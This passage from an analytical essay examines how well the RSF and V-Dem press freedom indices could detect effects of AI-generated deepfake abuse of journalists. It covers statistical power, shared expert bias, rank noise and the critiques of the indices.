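The RSF and V-Dem indices give each country one score a year. The editions published in 2026 mainly describe 2025, so the surge of Grok images in January 2026 can affect only the 2027 editions. Those scores will also reflect a year of elections, lawsuits, newspaper closures and wars. An interrupted time series would have only one measurement for each country after the surge.

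A comparison between countries could reliably detect only a very large effect. Suppose RSF scores typically move by three points a year for ordinary reasons, and a researcher compares ten countries that banned Grok with the other 170. The ban would have to change the overall score by about 2.7 points for the study to detect the effect reliably. If the ban affected only safety, the safety score would have to change by about 14 points, which is implausible for a ban on one tool among many.

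V-Dem's experts also read the same news. This matters more for AI-assisted abuse than for arrests or closures, because few of the experts will have seen such abuse themselves. After a year of headlines about deepfakes, they may all rate journalists as more frightened, whether or not anything changed in newsrooms. Some may have read that self-censorship rose by 63 per cent, a figure based on V-Dem's earlier ratings, so those ratings could influence the next ones.

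V-Dem's model corrects for strict and unreliable experts, but not for errors they all share. If each expert's rating is typically off by half a unit, and their errors are independent, the average of five experts is typically off by 0.22. If half the variance in their errors comes from relying on the same news stories, the average is typically off by 0.39. Recruiting a hundred experts instead of five would only reduce this to 0.36.

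More detailed questions would help a little. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) accompanies V-Dem's main survey. The first nine questions in its section on digital media freedom are all about governments, such as whether they filter the internet, shut down social media or monitor what people post. V-Dem could add a question on fake images and recordings of journalists, but its experts would mostly know about famous targets such as Dinko Gruhonjić, not a young reporter at a regional paper. The Worlds of Journalism Study is better placed to ask. Its next round could make the byline question compulsory and add one on fake images and cloned voices that covers the past year instead of the past five.

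### Bias, and what the indices do well

Governments that rank low often attack the RSF index. In 2023, India fell 11 places to 161st of 180, below Afghanistan. *Press freedom index* (Rajpurohit, 2023) reports that the Indian government rejected the index as "non-transparent", which RSF called an attempt to "destabilize" it. The government has an interest in discrediting the ranking, but its criticism could still be right.

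A fall in rank is a poor guide to what happened in a country, because many countries have similar scores. If 11 countries are within two points of each other, a two-point change can move one of them from the top of the group to the bottom. Scores are also hard to compare between countries when specialists mainly rate their own, because they may apply different standards. Specialists who are used to a combative press might give a set of restrictions 40 points, while those who have lived through worse might give the same restrictions 55. V-Dem uses a model designed to correct for these differences, which a plain average of answers cannot do.

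*The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world*, published in the French magazine Conflits in May 2026, accepts that RSF is indispensable as a watchdog but argues that its ranking can reflect a Western view, even unintentionally, and should include more local indicators. Researchers could test this by comparing the ranking with the Worlds of Journalism survey. If RSF consistently ranked African and Asian countries lower than their own journalists' answers would suggest, that would support the argument but not prove it, because journalists in repressive countries may answer cautiously.

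Bias also matters less for some purposes than for others. If RSF scored India ten points too low every year, India's rank would be wrong, but the yearly change in its score would be right. A bias that grows as specialists become more pessimistic would distort the yearly change as well.

The best argument for expert ratings is that they cover places where nobody can survey journalists safely. The research teams in China and the United Arab Emirates left the safety questions out of the Worlds of Journalism survey, so neither country is in its index, but V-Dem can still find people who know how the press works there. V-Dem's self-censorship ratings also go back to 1789, so its data can show how the press fared under a dictatorship or after a change of regime. Differences as large as the one between Norway and Eritrea are far bigger than any plausible error in the ratings.

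Indices are less convincing as evidence of what a free press achieves. UNESCO reports that freedom of expression accounts statistically for 91 per cent of the variation between countries in government accountability, and takes this as strong evidence that free expression sustains oversight. But if the accountability measure is V-Dem's own, it already includes ratings of the media, so part of the correlation comes from counting the same ratings on both sides. The American studies of newspaper closures and congressional coverage are much better evidence, because they measured interest rates and witness appearances, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the press.

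An index can still help researchers choose comparison groups. In a study of Denmark's new right to one's own likeness, scores from the years before the law would narrow the choice to a handful of countries whose press was about as free as Denmark's. A sudden fall in one country's legal score would also be a sign that something other than deepfakes had changed there.
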